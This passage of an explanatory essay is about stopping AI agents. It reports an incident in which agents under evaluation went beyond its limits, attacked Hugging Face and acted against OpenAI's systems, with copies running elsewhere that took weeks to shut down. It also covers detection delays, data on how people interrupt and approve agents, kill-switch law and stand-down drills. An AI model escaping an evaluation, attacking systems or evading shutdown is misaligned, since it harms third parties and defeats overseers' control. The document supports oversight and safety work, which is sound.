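Detection took 11 days from the start of the incident. After the alert, OpenAI needed about a day to identify the source and begin containment, but the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for almost a week. METR does not know why so many runs ended on 12 July, and nothing in either account suggests that a person stopped them because of the attack. A faster stop mechanism would have helped Hugging Face only if the alert had also come much earlier. The stop on 20 July was still useful, because agents had been acting against OpenAI's own systems the day before.

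Stopping the evaluation dealt with the immediate danger, but the same model and related models were also running elsewhere. The shutdowns on 23 and 29 July show how much longer it can take to find every copy.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation of the same kind, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

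Under a new rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding worrying behaviour. It contacts them at any time of day for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

An hour would have been short enough in July, when about three days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be far too long for a fault like Knight's. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement after the event, when it knew what to look for.

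### How often people interrupt an agent

Most agents do ordinary work, and the person who started them usually has to notice any mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It measures work in turns, which run from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

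People who had used Claude Code about ten times interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and the higher rate shows that experienced users still supervise to some extent, but not that they supervise better. If their turns lasted 1.8 times as long, the same chance of an interruption per minute would raise the rate from 5% to 9%.

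The rate also does not show how many dangerous actions people catch, or whether they interrupt in time. Suppose the agent is about to do serious damage in 10 of 1,000 turns, and the user interrupts 90. Those 90 could include all ten dangerous turns or none. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

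Anthropic used Claude to classify these reasons and, because of privacy restrictions, could not check the classifications by reading the conversations. The data cover only one company's product, which people mostly use for programming. Programmers can often reverse a bad change to their code, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people supervise agents that make payments.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on difficult tasks. This can prevent mistakes, but only those the agent recognises as possible problems.

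### A test with a known danger

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a test, published by Anthropic, of how often people catch a dangerous action. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

The software paused for the testers' approval, which made their task easier than noticing that a running agent has gone wrong. They may also have cared less about the consequences than they would have in their own work. Still, 13.6% is low enough to suggest that repeated approval is weak protection. People who have clicked "yes" many times without harm have little reason to read the next request closely.

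Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Willison, auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Adding human approval would help little. If people and software make mistakes independently, both would miss 9.5% of the dangerous commands (0.11 × 0.864), compared with 11% for the software alone. If they tend to miss the same commands, the benefit would be smaller. Willison wants more independent confirmation, particularly of how well auto mode resists deliberate attacks.

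It might be better to ask people to approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents. A person would then face 8 requests per 1,000 actions and could give each one more attention. The software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the person would still need enough information to judge them.

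### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal requirement for a stop control on AI systems. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to override the system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A button alone would not be enough, because they must also be able to recognise the tendency to rely too much on the system.

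The requirement was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary programming agent would usually fall outside both groups.

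The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). On 20 September, The Indian Express (2026) described it as stalled. IT Brew mentions a Senate bill from September that proposes an "emergency button".

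The House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

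The bill sets no maximum stopping time, so a company could have the required controls and still take days to find every copy. It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents that allow the government to act. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a structured test, so it might have been excluded, although lawyers could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had gone beyond its intended limits.

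California has so far asked only for advice. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to recommend safety measures for the most advanced AI models, including emergency shutdown mechanisms that independent organisations would keep testing. His office named four advisers five days later. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required companies to install a shutdown mechanism.

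Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance in August 2026 that focuses on how to make a stop work. According to Gulf News, it warns that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, and emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the agent's connection to the computers running its model. The NCSC also recommends giving agents access only to what they need, which limits the damage they can do before anyone intervenes. The guidance is not binding, but it comes closer to the layered stop than a general requirement for an off switch does.

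### Whether the missing part is legal

Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that stopping an AI system takes legal authority as well as technical control. He analyzed 1,213 AI incidents from an initial set of 1,400. Financial Express reports that about 80% of the analyzed incidents had no usable stop, and that in four out of five of those cases the missing element was legal rather than technical.

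| Result | Share of the 1,213 incidents | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable stop | 20% | 240 |
| No usable stop, mainly for legal reasons | 64% | 780 |
| No usable stop, mainly for technical reasons | 16% | 190 |

The 80% figure depends on what counts as "usable", which Financial Express does not define. Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The company can switch it off at any time, but patients cannot, and there may be no regulator with the power to order it. A researcher would count this as a usable stop if the question were whether anyone could have stopped the chatbot, but not if it were whether someone other than the company had a legal right to stop it. Counting only stops that outsiders have a legal right to use would produce a large legal gap.

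The emphasis on law fits Perez's argument that the power to order an emergency shutdown should exist at the infrastructure level, such as in the data centres where models run, and not depend on the company. A company may hesitate to stop a profitable product, just as the managers of Claymore and Tartan hesitated to stop producing oil. Someone with clear authority to stop the system could overrule the company.

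Most of the incidents involved a legal gap, but if nobody had the authority to order a shutdown, nobody tried one, and the technical controls might have failed in some of those cases too. Like records of machinery accidents, the collection also leaves out cases where a stop prevented all harm, so the 80% is not the chance that a stop will be unavailable when an AI system goes wrong.

### When stopping does harm

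A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the system. The Indian Express names power grids and finance as areas where an abrupt shutdown could disrupt daily life. The House bill would require the government to consider this risk when it writes the detailed rules, and to consider milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its functions or moving users to a backup.

A backup helps only if it can handle the work. Suppose agents process 600 urgent requests an hour and the staff who replace them can manage 100. A two-hour shutdown would leave 1,000 requests waiting. The organisation could reduce this backlog by stopping only the faulty function. It could also decide beforehand which requests staff should handle first.

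The safe state required by Article 14 will therefore differ between systems. A trading program may only need to stop sending orders while people deal with the existing positions. An agent moving customer records may have to finish or reverse the current change before it stops, because stopping partway could leave two databases inconsistent. This exception should be as small as possible so that a faulty agent doesn't keep working longer than a safe stop requires.

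Somebody also has to decide when to restart a stopped system. Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who may stop a system and who may approve restarting it. At Knight, staff would have had to confirm that all eight servers had the right code before reconnecting them.

### Stand-down drills

Organisations can practise stopping their agents to find out whether the stop works. In a *stand-down drill*, as Homeland Security Newswire describes it, an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The drill should include agents working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. METR reports that about 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

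The result depends on what the organisation measures. Here is an invented drill with 20 agents that handle payments:

| Time after the alert | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4 min | The person on call decides to stop the agents |
| 5 min | They send the stop command |
| 5 min 10 s | The control screen shows all 20 agents as stopped |
| 9 min | The payment system sends the last queued payment |
| 35 min | The last agent's credentials expire |

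The control screen showed a stopping time of 10 seconds, but payments continued for 4 minutes after the command. One agent could have accessed accounts for half an hour if any copy had still been running. The organisation should therefore take its measurements from the systems the agents act on, such as the payment system's records. It should also record how many copies the command missed, whether any restarted, how long staff took to repair the effects and whether essential services kept running.

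The first four minutes are just as important. A drill that staff expect will not show how long they take to notice a problem or whether they hesitate to stop useful work. A better drill would begin with an unannounced fault in a copy of the system that handles only dummy payments. Some drills should also take place at night, with the usual decision-maker unavailable.

A company can repeat the technical part of a software shutdown drill quickly, so the 29 successful drills that could take a chemical plant years would take an afternoon. But 29 repetitions of the same shutdown would not reveal an agent missing from the company's list or a server that a technician forgot to update. The drills have to vary the number of agents, their tasks and the systems they can reach, and the company has to repeat them after major changes. Testing how staff respond takes longer, because staff who have done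 several drills in one afternoon will expect the next.
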